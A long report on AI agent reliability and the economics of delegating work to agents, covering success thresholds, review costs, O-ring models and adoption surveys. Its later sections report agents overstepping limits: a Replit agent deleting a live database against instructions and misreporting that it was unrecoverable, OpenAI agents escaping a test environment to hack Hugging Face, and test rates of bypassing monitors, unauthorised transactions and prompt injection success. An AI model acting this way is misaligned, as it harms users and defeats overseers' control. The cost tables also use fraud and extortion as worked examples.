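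Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. Over a large and varied workload, both make about the same number of mistakes. But a company can test the consistent agent to find which tasks it fails, and assign those to people. Testing can't identify safe tasks for the inconsistent agent, because it has a 10% chance of failing any of them.

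In recent tests on software tasks, repeated attempts at the same task tended to end alike. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. One task therefore accounted for three of the five failures, and the other two fell on one or two further tasks. The model solved 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs, so its pass^3, the share of tasks solved every time, was 86% or 90%. If failures had been spread randomly across the runs, it would have been about 78%. METR's runs show the same tendency.

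Repeating an identical task is only one way to test reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) also consider whether an agent copes with changes such as a reworded request, whether anyone can predict when it will fail, and how much harm its failures do. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study dates from early 2026 and does not cover the latest models.

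Conditions often change in companies' ordinary work. A company may test an agent on last month's invoices and then let it process this month's, which will differ in layout, wording or currency. Rerunning the old invoices would measure pass^k, but the company would need new ones to test whether the agent can handle such differences.

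## How much reliability makes delegation pay

The reliability threshold is the success rate above which using an agent in a particular way is worthwhile. It depends on how much a success helps, how much harm a failure does, and whether someone checks the work before it takes effect. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents that finish fewer than half of their longer tasks without help, but a company could lose money by letting an agent that fails 1% of the time approve payments.

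### Letting an agent work alone

Suppose that a success is worth *V*, a failure causes a loss of *L*, and each run costs *C* whatever its outcome. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected gain from a run is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C*

Unsupervised use beats doing nothing when this is positive, which means that

*p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*V* + *L*)

The table applies the formula to three cases with invented amounts. Each run has 30 steps that must all succeed, and the last column comes from the product rule.

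| Case | *V* | *L* | *C* | Success rate needed | Error rate allowed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a payment | $20 | $2,000 | $1 | 99.1% | 0.03% |
| One attempt in a mass fraud | $500 | $0.50 | $1 | 0.3% | 18% |
| An extortion attempt | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100 | 33% | 3.6% |

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps completes 74% of such runs. That is more than enough for either crime, but the company would lose about $507 per payment on average. The fraudster's threshold is so low partly because *L* covers only the fraudster's own loss, such as a blocked email account, not the harm to victims.

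Changing *L* while keeping *V* and *C* fixed shows how much depends on the cost of failure:

| Loss from a failure | Payment approval | Mass fraud | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| $50 | 73% | 9% | 0.15% |
| $2,000 | 99.1% | 80% | 2% |
| $50,000 | 99.96% | 99% | 33% |

A fraudster who lost $2,000 on every failed attempt would need an 80% success rate. A company that has an agent search thousands of websites for sales leads loses little when one search fails, so its threshold is low. If runs cost nothing, the odds of success only have to exceed the ratio of *L* to *V*, which is 100 to 1 for the payment and 1 to 1,000 for the fraud. Free runs would barely change the payment threshold, from 99.1% to 99.0%, but would cut the fraud threshold from 0.3% to 0.1%.

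For a company, the alternative to using an agent is often having a person do the job, rather than leaving it undone. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a threshold for choosing an agent over a chat assistant, and the same reasoning applies to choosing an agent over a clerk. The agent is worth using if its success rate falls short of the alternative's by no more than the savings per task divided by the cost of a failure. If a clerk gets 99.9% of payments right and costs $10 more per payment than the agent, and each failure costs $2,000, the agent needs a success rate of at least 99.4%. The more a failure costs, the closer the agent's success rate must be to the clerk's.

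The formula also treats *L* as a known average. If one failure in 100 costs $200,000 and the others cost nothing, the average is still $2,000. But an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has an expensive failure only once in 10,000 runs, so a company could use it for months and conclude that its failures were harmless.

### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose that a person could do the job for *H*, and that reviewing the agent's work costs *R*. If the reviewer catches every failure and a person then redoes the work, the average cost is *C* + *R* + (1 − *p*)*H*. This is less than *H* when

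*p* > (*C* + *R*) / *H*

With *H* = $60, *R* = $15 and *C* = $3, the threshold is 30%. Over 30 steps, that allows an error rate of 3.9% per step, more than 100 times the rate allowed in the payment case. The formula no longer includes *L* because a failure wastes only a run and a review. Supervised use of an agent can therefore spread even while errors prevent people from using it unsupervised.

*GDPval* (2025), a test in which experts compare models' work with that of professionals, includes a similar calculation. It adds up the time for the model's attempt, the expert's review and, when the expert does not prefer the model's work, doing the job by hand. With review and rework included, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts these results with OpenAI's announcement of the test, which called models "roughly 100x faster and 100x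 cheaper than industry experts".

Lijo calculates that review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never failed. Review therefore takes about 28% as long as doing the job by hand, so if only time matters, delegation pays when the model's success rate is above about 28%. A success rate of 38.5% would produce both ends of the reported range, a speedup of 1.12 times if a person redoes every failure and 1.39 times if the model retries until it succeeds. The calculation may underestimate the time GPT-5 saves, since a draft can be usable without being better than a professional's, and repairing it may take less time than starting again.

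Success rates on some professional work now fall near this kind of threshold. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on professional workbooks. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median configuration passed 19.3%. At a threshold of 30%, delegation would pay only with those two models. If review cost $6 instead of $15, the threshold would fall to 15%, and delegation would pay with at least half of the configurations.

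Once a company has a reviewer, it should compare unsupervised use with supervised use. Dropping the review saves *R* on every run, but a failure then costs *V* + *L* instead of *H*. This pays only if

1 − *p* < *R* / (*V* + *L* − *H*)

With the same costs as before, *V* = $100 and *L* = $2,000, supervised use is cheaper than human work once the agent's success rate reaches 30%. Unsupervised use is better than leaving the task undone from 95.4%, but it is better than supervised use only above 99.3%. At 97%, an unsupervised run gains $34 on average and a supervised one gains $80. Agents can therefore improve a great deal before a company would gain by removing its reviewers.

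### When the reviewer can stop

Real reviewers miss errors, and they decide how carefully to look. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance that an error remains undetected falls exponentially with time. Checking then pays only if the agent's error rate is above

(average time to find an error) / (cost of an undetected error − cost of repairing it)

with all three measured in minutes. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with it later, checking stops paying when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

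Above that level, a reviewer who knows the agent's error rate and minimises total time lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts, whatever that error rate is. Reducing the agent's error rate from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but leaves as many errors in the finished work. Making errors easier to find does improve the finished work. The constant 0.85% depends on the exponential formula, and Lijo found that undetected errors vary with the agent's error rate under other assumptions about how checking works.

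A reviewer who trusts an agent too much loses more time than they seem to save. If the reviewer thinks the agent makes a tenth as many errors as it does, and the true rate is above 8.5%, the work appears about 12 minutes faster per draft but takes 33.5 minutes more once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment used one model as the reviewer and did not test people.

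An employee may also have less to lose than the employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this by giving the worker and the institution separate gains and losses. In Lijo's example, suppose the company loses 600 minutes to an undetected error but the employee loses only 60. Checking stops being worth the employee's time once the error rate falls to 10%, nearly twelve times the company's threshold. Unsupervised use could then spread inside a company even though the company would lose from it.

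To justify no longer checking an agent's work, a company needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. Lijo calculates that the company would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. That is feasible for invoices. For jobs that take a person a week, it would mean checking nearly seven years' worth of human work, and the evidence could stop applying if the company switched to a new model or a different kind of job.

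Companies can also have agents do much of the checking. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated teams of developers and agents to find the cheapest mix. Teams with medium or highly capable agents cost less than human teams in almost all scenarios, while weak agents offered no consistent advantage. On average, 61% of the agent budget went to security audits, code review and writing tests, and 28% to building features. With capable agents, the human developers spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs.

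### What a success costs

If failures do no harm and someone can recognise them, an agent can try again. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) therefore compares models by the expected cost of a correct solution, and compares that cost with what a human expert would cost. The expected cost is infinite for a model that never succeeds, and when attempts are independent, it equals the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success.

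A high failure rate can make an expensive model even more expensive per success. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of how errors compound over the rounds of a question game, Claude Opus 5 cost $0.97 per game and $2.36 per win, while GLM-5.3 cost $0.24 per game and $0.36 per win. Claude Opus 5 was four times as expensive per game but nearly seven times as expensive per win, because it won less often.

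The cost per success grows with task length because each attempt takes more work and fewer attempts succeed. The table shows how the falling success rate raises the average number of attempts per success, for tasks one to 16 times as long as the agent's 50% horizon.

| Curve | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 2 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 11 | 39 |
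| Log-logistic, *β* = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 0.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

A person's cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task, so at some length the person becomes cheaper than the agent. In the forum post *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) inferred a sharp limit to the tasks for which agents are viable, and argued that cheaper computing could hardly shift this limit.

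Stakenborg's calculator, *The Half-Life Tax*, starts from a cost of $0.22 per step and 80 steps for every hour of human work. An attempt then costs $17.60 per hour of task length, compared with $150 for a person, so the agent is cheaper if it needs fewer than about 8.5 attempts per success. With a 50% horizon of five hours, a person becomes cheaper for tasks longer than about 15 hours under a constant hazard, or about 25 hours under the calculator's optional Weibull curve with *k* = 0.7. Under a constant hazard, a 40-hour task would need an average of 256 attempts and cost $180,000, compared with $6,000 for a person.

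A sensible company would not pay that, because it could let the agent try once, at a cost of $704, and give the job to a person if the attempt failed. Trying once and retrying until the agent succeeds both save money when *p* > *C*/*H*, so they reach the limit at the same task length. Past that length, trying once adds at most 12% to the cost of using a person, however unlikely success becomes. The forum model is right that there is a limit, but its costs rise so steeply beyond it because it assumes that the company never stops retrying.

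The model also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Repeated runs on METR's tasks usually all pass or all fail, so a second attempt helps much less often than the model predicts. METR's Tom Cunningham (2026) similarly writes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can broadly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, with few tasks in between. If so, the limit is mostly ability, and a company would learn more from one cheap attempt than from calculating average costs.

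By default, the model overestimates the benefit of using agents because it assumes that recognising a failure takes no human time. If reviewing each attempt took 20% of the time a person would need for the whole task, the limit would fall from 15 hours to about 8 under a constant hazard, and from 25 to about 10 under the Weibull curve. Splitting the task helps if someone can check the parts separately. Eight five-hour parts, each with a 50% chance of success, would need 16 attempts on average and cost about $1,400 before review.

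The effect of cheaper computing on the limit depends on the curve. Under a constant hazard, each halving of the cost adds one 50% horizon to the limit, so a tenfold price cut raises it from 15 hours to just 32. Under a log-logistic curve with *β* = 1, the same cut extends it about elevenfold. The claim that prices hardly matter therefore depends on assuming a constant hazard, which Ord stopped doing after seeing Hamilton's results. Cheaper computing does not reduce review costs, however, and this supports a weaker version of the claim.

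The assumption about progress is now the most outdated. Stakenborg used a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach 40 hours in November 2027. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, recent models could finish tasks that take about a working week. With a 40-hour horizon and the calculator's other inputs unchanged, the limit would be 124 to 200 hours.

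Those figures apply to tidy tasks. OpenAI's October results imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours for the work its researchers delegate, which would put the economic limit at 7 to 11 hours before counting any cost of review. A limit of about a working day is therefore still plausible for some real work, even though the forecast for benchmarks was a year too slow.

### What agents cost to run

The calculator's hourly cost is only a default, and real costs vary widely. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace, using a METR chart that shows how the length of task each agent can do increases with spending. At each agent's cheapest point on the chart, the hourly cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

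Agents cost much more per hour near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon. Half of attempts fail at the horizon, so each success costs even more. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as horizons grew. If so, the task lengths in METR's trend would exceed those that companies can afford to delegate.

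That evidence was weak. The chart covered few models, and Ord suspected that the costs given for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model. Dividing the spending allowed per task by the 50% horizon can also overstate the cost of a typical task, because the horizon partly reflects successes on longer and more expensive tasks.

By late 2026, prices varied too much between models for a single hourly rate to apply to all agents. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether agents can be trusted to spend money, reports that the cost of running the model ranged from $0.015 per research question for GPT-6 Luna to $2.69 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. More expensive models did not reliably show better judgment. On a normalised measure of wasted spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 66 and GPT-6 Luna 71, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 21 at $2.20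 per question and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 25 at $0.29.

If a run in the invented cases cost the same as the cheapest or the most expensive of these questions, the payment threshold would stay between 99.0% and 99.1%, while the fraud threshold would range from 0.1% to 0.6%. Cheap models therefore matter most to people who make many attempts and lose little when one fails. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, Watkins (2026) describes a pattern in which older abilities quickly become cheaper while the newest stay expensive, so the cost of a task that only the best models can do today should also fall.

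Some work can always be improved further by spending more. For this kind of work, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. Its example is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent could be the better choice for the first few improvements and a person for the later ones.

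### When one weak task spoils the rest

The thresholds so far treat a job as one unit that succeeds or fails. In a company, an agent's output usually feeds into other people's work, and economists have a model for this. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality *q*, the share of the product's maximum value that remains on average after a worker has done the task. Apart from the contribution of capital, expected output is proportional to

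*q*1 × *q*2 × … × *q*n

This applies the product rule to monetary value. It also covers partial damage, because a *q* of 0.95 can mean either a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value.

Because the tasks' success rates multiply, an unreliable agent does the most damage where everyone else is reliable. Suppose a product requires ten tasks, and people complete each one successfully 99% of the time. Replacing one person with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time lowers the chance of a flawless product from 90% to 73%. If the other nine tasks each succeed only 80% of the time, the same replacement lowers it from 13% to 11%. Kremer used this logic to explain why firms group highly skilled workers together. It also suggests that the most careful firms have the most to lose from an unreliable agent.

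In a variant of the model, workers perform the tasks in order and can discard a faulty item before anyone does more work on it. The most skilled workers then take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most accumulated value. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure but painted the face and hands himself. The same reasoning favours using agents for early drafts and leaving the final stages to people.

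In Kremer's model, a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job, where it can. The hypothetical fraud resembles this second kind, because 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, yield three successes on average, and the failures do the fraudster little harm. The payment example doesn't resemble it, because a second agent can't undo the first one's $2,000 mistake.

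Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, apply the O-ring idea to the placement of human checks. An agent performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, and the agent repeats the whole chain if it is wrong. If one check takes time *t*, the expected checking time is

*t* / (*q*1 × *q*2 × … × *q*n)

where each *q* is now the chance that the agent gets a step right. Handing one step back to a person breaks the chain and may require an extra check, so it can be cheaper to let the agent do a step it is bad at. In one of their examples, the agent succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time. Giving each step to whoever does it more cheaply in isolation costs 35.4 units of time, but giving the agent all three costs 15.6.

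The best arrangement of checks changes abruptly as agents improve. For 30 equally hard steps, with checks that all take the same time, the formula gives three checks as the best number at an error rate of 10% per step, two at 5%, and a single check at the end below about 4.5%. But a long chain may be harder to check than a short one, and the formula assumes that the final check catches every earlier mistake. Demirer and colleagues found that in documented business processes, AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring steps, as their model predicts.

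In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider what happens to the tasks that people keep. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others and does them better. In the model, quality is proportional to the time spent. If a machine takes over five of ten equal tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five, and output rises as long as the machine does its tasks more than half as well as the worker did.

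An agent has to be more reliable than this suggests if the worker's success rate is already near 100%, because that rate can't double. Suppose the worker is 99% reliable on each of ten tasks, and delegating five of them frees enough time to raise this to 99.5% on the rest. The agent would then have to succeed 98.5% of the time on each of its five tasks to keep the chance of a flawless result the same.

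## How companies use agents and what holds them back

If delegating to agents is worthwhile when mistakes do little harm and the work is easy to check, we would expect companies to let agents act alone on such work and keep people involved elsewhere. Much of what companies do fits this prediction, but some hold back and others rush ahead for reasons that have little to do with error rates.

### What builders did in 2025

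For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents in regular use or pilot projects. They define an agent as a system that combines a language model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks.

Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes ten steps without error 90% of the time, so with a short limit most runs contain no errors, and in the rest a person can step in soon after the first mistake. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then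 reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent choose its own steps freely, in an isolated test environment with automated tests.

Human review was the most common way to check results. In the survey, 74% of respondents used it, 52% had another model judge the results, and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could name several methods). All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also used human review. Some sent experts the answers with low confidence scores, along with a random sample of the rest.

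Of the 29 builders who ranked five groups of obstacles for Pan and colleagues, 11 (38%) put "core technical performance" first, 5 (17%) put compliance and user trust first, and 1 (3%) put transparency and governance first. The paper concludes that reliability is the main obstacle. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and the top category also includes speed, computing limits and the ability to serve more users. The respondents also already had agents in use, so a company whose lawyers had vetoed its agent would not appear in the results.

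### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of use rather than a survey. The records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from the interface other companies use to build Claude into their software. The paper defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which is broader than the definition at the start of this report.

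The median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for problems.

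This growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released better models. If error rates alone determined how much people delegate, a better model should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that users gradually build up trust and attempt more ambitious work. They may also learn from experience which tasks the agent does reliably, which is useful because agents tend to pass or fail the same task consistently. Some of the difference may arise because people who found the agent unreliable stopped using it long before their 750th session.

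Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the 45-minute stretches with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the 45 minutes are time the agent spent running, while METR's figure is the time a person would need for the same task. Part of this gap would exist even if users judged the agent perfectly, because few of them would accept failure half the time. If the hazard is constant, a 50% horizon of five hours implies a 95% horizon of about 22 minutes, and the other curves imply a shorter one.

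In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications without access to any later reviews in customers' own systems. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so an agent that answers customers' emails may take one in every run while most runs contain none. If they were instead spread at random, 55% of runs with 100 actions would contain at least one.

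People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Less involvement can make sense even though complex tasks offer more chances to fail. Approving every step becomes impractical in a long run, and a single check at the end can take less effort than many along the way.

### How many companies let agents act alone

Surveys from the second half of 2026 give very different figures for companies' use of agents, largely because they count different things. The lowest figure comes from the Russian trade publication Sostav, whose *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026) reports that 10% of companies let agents make decisions without a person.

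In an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, 41% said that agents in their organisations could make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). A manager might still review those decisions. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which more than half said that their AI could act on its own, a description that also covers systems that rarely do.

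VentureBeat's August survey came closer to measuring unsupervised use, but it asked only organisations that already had autonomous agents. In *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, Plumb (2026) reports that 56% of them either let some changes to live software go ahead based on automated tests alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop of 19 points in a month may reflect who answered more than what companies do.

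None of these figures measures the share of work that agents finish without human review. The surveys do suggest that many organisations have given agents authority before building controls. Only 6% of the leaders in the EY survey said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. At least 35% of organisations must therefore let agents make or approve material decisions without such controls. EY sells advice on AI controls, so it benefits from this finding. If the finding is right, though, high error rates are not holding these companies back as much as they should.

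Large companies are also expanding their use of agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. These figures don't measure supervision, since a company can roll out thousands of agents and still review everything they produce.

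### Software, customer service, finance and medicine

Agents' work is easiest to check in software development, where developers can test code within minutes and undo a bad change. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, while no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. In McKinsey's survey, companies most often scaled up agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

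Anthropic's figure overstates software's lead because coding takes many small actions. Suppose a typical software task takes 20 tool calls and other tasks take six, in line with the ranges that Khanal and colleagues gave for software and document work. Software would then account for half of all calls but only 23% of tasks. Software also has advantages besides being easy to check. Programmers were the first to build agents and know how to repair them, and developers can train models on code because a program can grade the answers. Easy checking therefore makes coding agents both more accurate and safer to use, and the two effects are hard to separate.

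Even in software, companies distinguish between a change they can test in private and one that reaches customers. In VentureBeat's survey, 56% of organisations with autonomous agents let some changes go live without human review or plan to within a year, so up to 44% do neither.

Customer service is harder to check, because no test can determine whether an answer was tactful or followed the company's policy in an unusual case, and the customer sees a mistake as soon as the agent makes it. Pan and colleagues found that builders gave particularly little freedom to agents that dealt with the public. They fixed the sequence of actions, restricted agents to certain documents and required a person's approval at critical points. About half of the agents in the survey served a company's own employees, and several teams said they had started with internal users because mistakes did less harm there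 and colleagues could correct them.

Although mistakes with money are expensive, 44% of the agents in the survey were used in finance and banking, nearly as many as the 48% in technology (an agent could count in both). This is consistent with the threshold account, which predicts widespread supervised use for work that is expensive when a person does it. The sample may also favour banks, since several of the study's authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and respondents probably came disproportionately from the authors' professional networks. In medical insurance, clinical staff make the final decision because the team behind the approval agent learns of some errors only after they have led to a financial loss or delayed a patient's treatment.

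Other industries fit the prediction less well. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in a survey let agents look up information but not take actions. Ordering too many umbrellas for a shop does far less harm than giving a hospital patient the wrong drug, so the harm from mistakes alone would not explain why so many retailers forbid agents to act. The prediction works better for comparing tasks within a company than for comparing industries.

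### Two incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. The agent had access to the application's live database as well as its code. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered the records, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

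A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, according to Outlook Business, citing Reuters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of a model released that September, traces the incident to difficult problems in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software.

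OpenAI then isolated its training and test environments more strictly and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop an agent. It also began requiring new models to pass behavioural tests before employees could use them, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. According to Outlook Business, the company told two US lawmakers that it was developing ways to shut down its AI tools automatically.

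Both companies restricted what an agent could access so that the next mistake would do less harm. In the threshold formula, this lowers the loss from a failure instead of relying only on a higher success rate. Such restrictions can take effect within weeks, and they still help if the next model makes unforeseen mistakes.

### Actions outside the assignment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent that cannot solve its assigned problem will attack something else. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It then hid a second piece of text, easier to reach but off limits, in the software that ran the test. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The system card gives a figure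 of 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol when it reasoned for as long as possible. Neither model had the safeguards that OpenAI adds for its customers.

Average accuracy would have revealed little of this difference. On ExploitGym as a whole, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 30% of problems and GPT-6 Astra on 42%. To a company, an agent that gives up after failing is much cheaper than one that breaks into another system. Suppose two agents each fail 10% of the time, and each failure costs $50, except that one in 20 of the second agent's failures costs $20,000. The average loss is $5 per run for the first agent and about $105 for the second.

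OpenAI also tested for more ordinary kinds of overstepping. The rates below come from situations designed to provoke such behaviour, so they are much higher than a company should expect in daily use.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a safety monitor that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
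| Made an unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction, with instructions on when to ask the user | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Took a destructive action | 2.9% | 0% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for approval cut unauthorised transactions by about 80%, nearly as much as replacing it with GPT-6 Astra did. A company with an older agent could therefore get much of the benefit of upgrading by adding a simple instruction.

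OpenAI warns that a violation rate of zero in one test does not prove that GPT-6 Astra will respect every limit. The system card also reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. So a company might see fewer violations but find the remaining ones harder to detect.

### Other explanations for slow adoption

Many companies do not use AI at all, and compounding errors can hardly be the reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), using US Census Bureau data, found that 18% of American firms used AI in any part of their business around the end of 2025. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reported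 that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. These figures include chatbots, so the firms that use no AI have not adopted even tools whose answers a person normally reads before acting on them.

In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%, even though both can buy the same models with the same error rates. A large company can spread the cost of building and testing an agent over many more repetitions of a task, which fits the threshold account. It can also afford specialists to connect the agent to its systems, an advantage unrelated to error rates. About 20% of respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

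Integration with older systems limited what agents could do in five of the 20 cases in Pan and colleagues' interviews. Errors grew with the complexity of the task in five cases, and gaps in testing came up in seven. Even a better model can cause trouble, because the instructions and tests around an agent fit the behavior of a particular model. One team had to keep an old model running because a new one would have broken its agent.

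Agents also fail because they lack information they need. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. When Claude stopped on its own, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague request and 12% were to get passwords or other access. Missing context causes errors, so it is partly the same problem as unreliability, but it needs a different remedy because even a more capable model has no access to an unrecorded agreement between two colleagues.

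Security is harder to separate from reliability, and surveys often combine them. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers worried about the accuracy and security of agents. The builders Pan and colleagues interviewed put the quality of results ahead of security, but many had already reduced the security risk by giving agents read-only access to data.

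An attacker can also make an agent fail far more often than it does in normal use. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks. According to OpenAI's system card, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. A company whose agent has a measured success rate of 99.9% on its own invoices could therefore still be unable to trust it with invoices from strangers.

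The evidence on legal liability is the weakest. Only one of the 29 builders ranked transparency and governance, the group that includes liability, as the main obstacle, but builders are the wrong people to ask about it. Liability also makes failures more expensive, so a company needs agents to succeed more often. It could keep a company from using agents even if they made fewer mistakes than its employees, for instance if the law required a named person to approve each decision.

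### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) repeats the forecast and cites unclear value and governance failures as causes. Growth in agent use does not refute the forecast, because the deadline is still a year away and companies can start many projects while they cancel many others.

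The closest thing to a test is a survey reported in *AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026), in which 71% of respondents said fewer than half of their department's agents reached long-term production. If all departments had the same number of agents, the share of agents that never got that far could be from about 36% to 86%. A cancellation rate above 40% is therefore easily possible. But an agent that never reaches long-term use is not always a cancelled project, since a team may try three versions and keep the best.

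Even if Gartner is right, compounding errors may not be the cause of the cancellations. Unreliable agents can make a project's value unclear, but a project can also fail because the task was not worth automating. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

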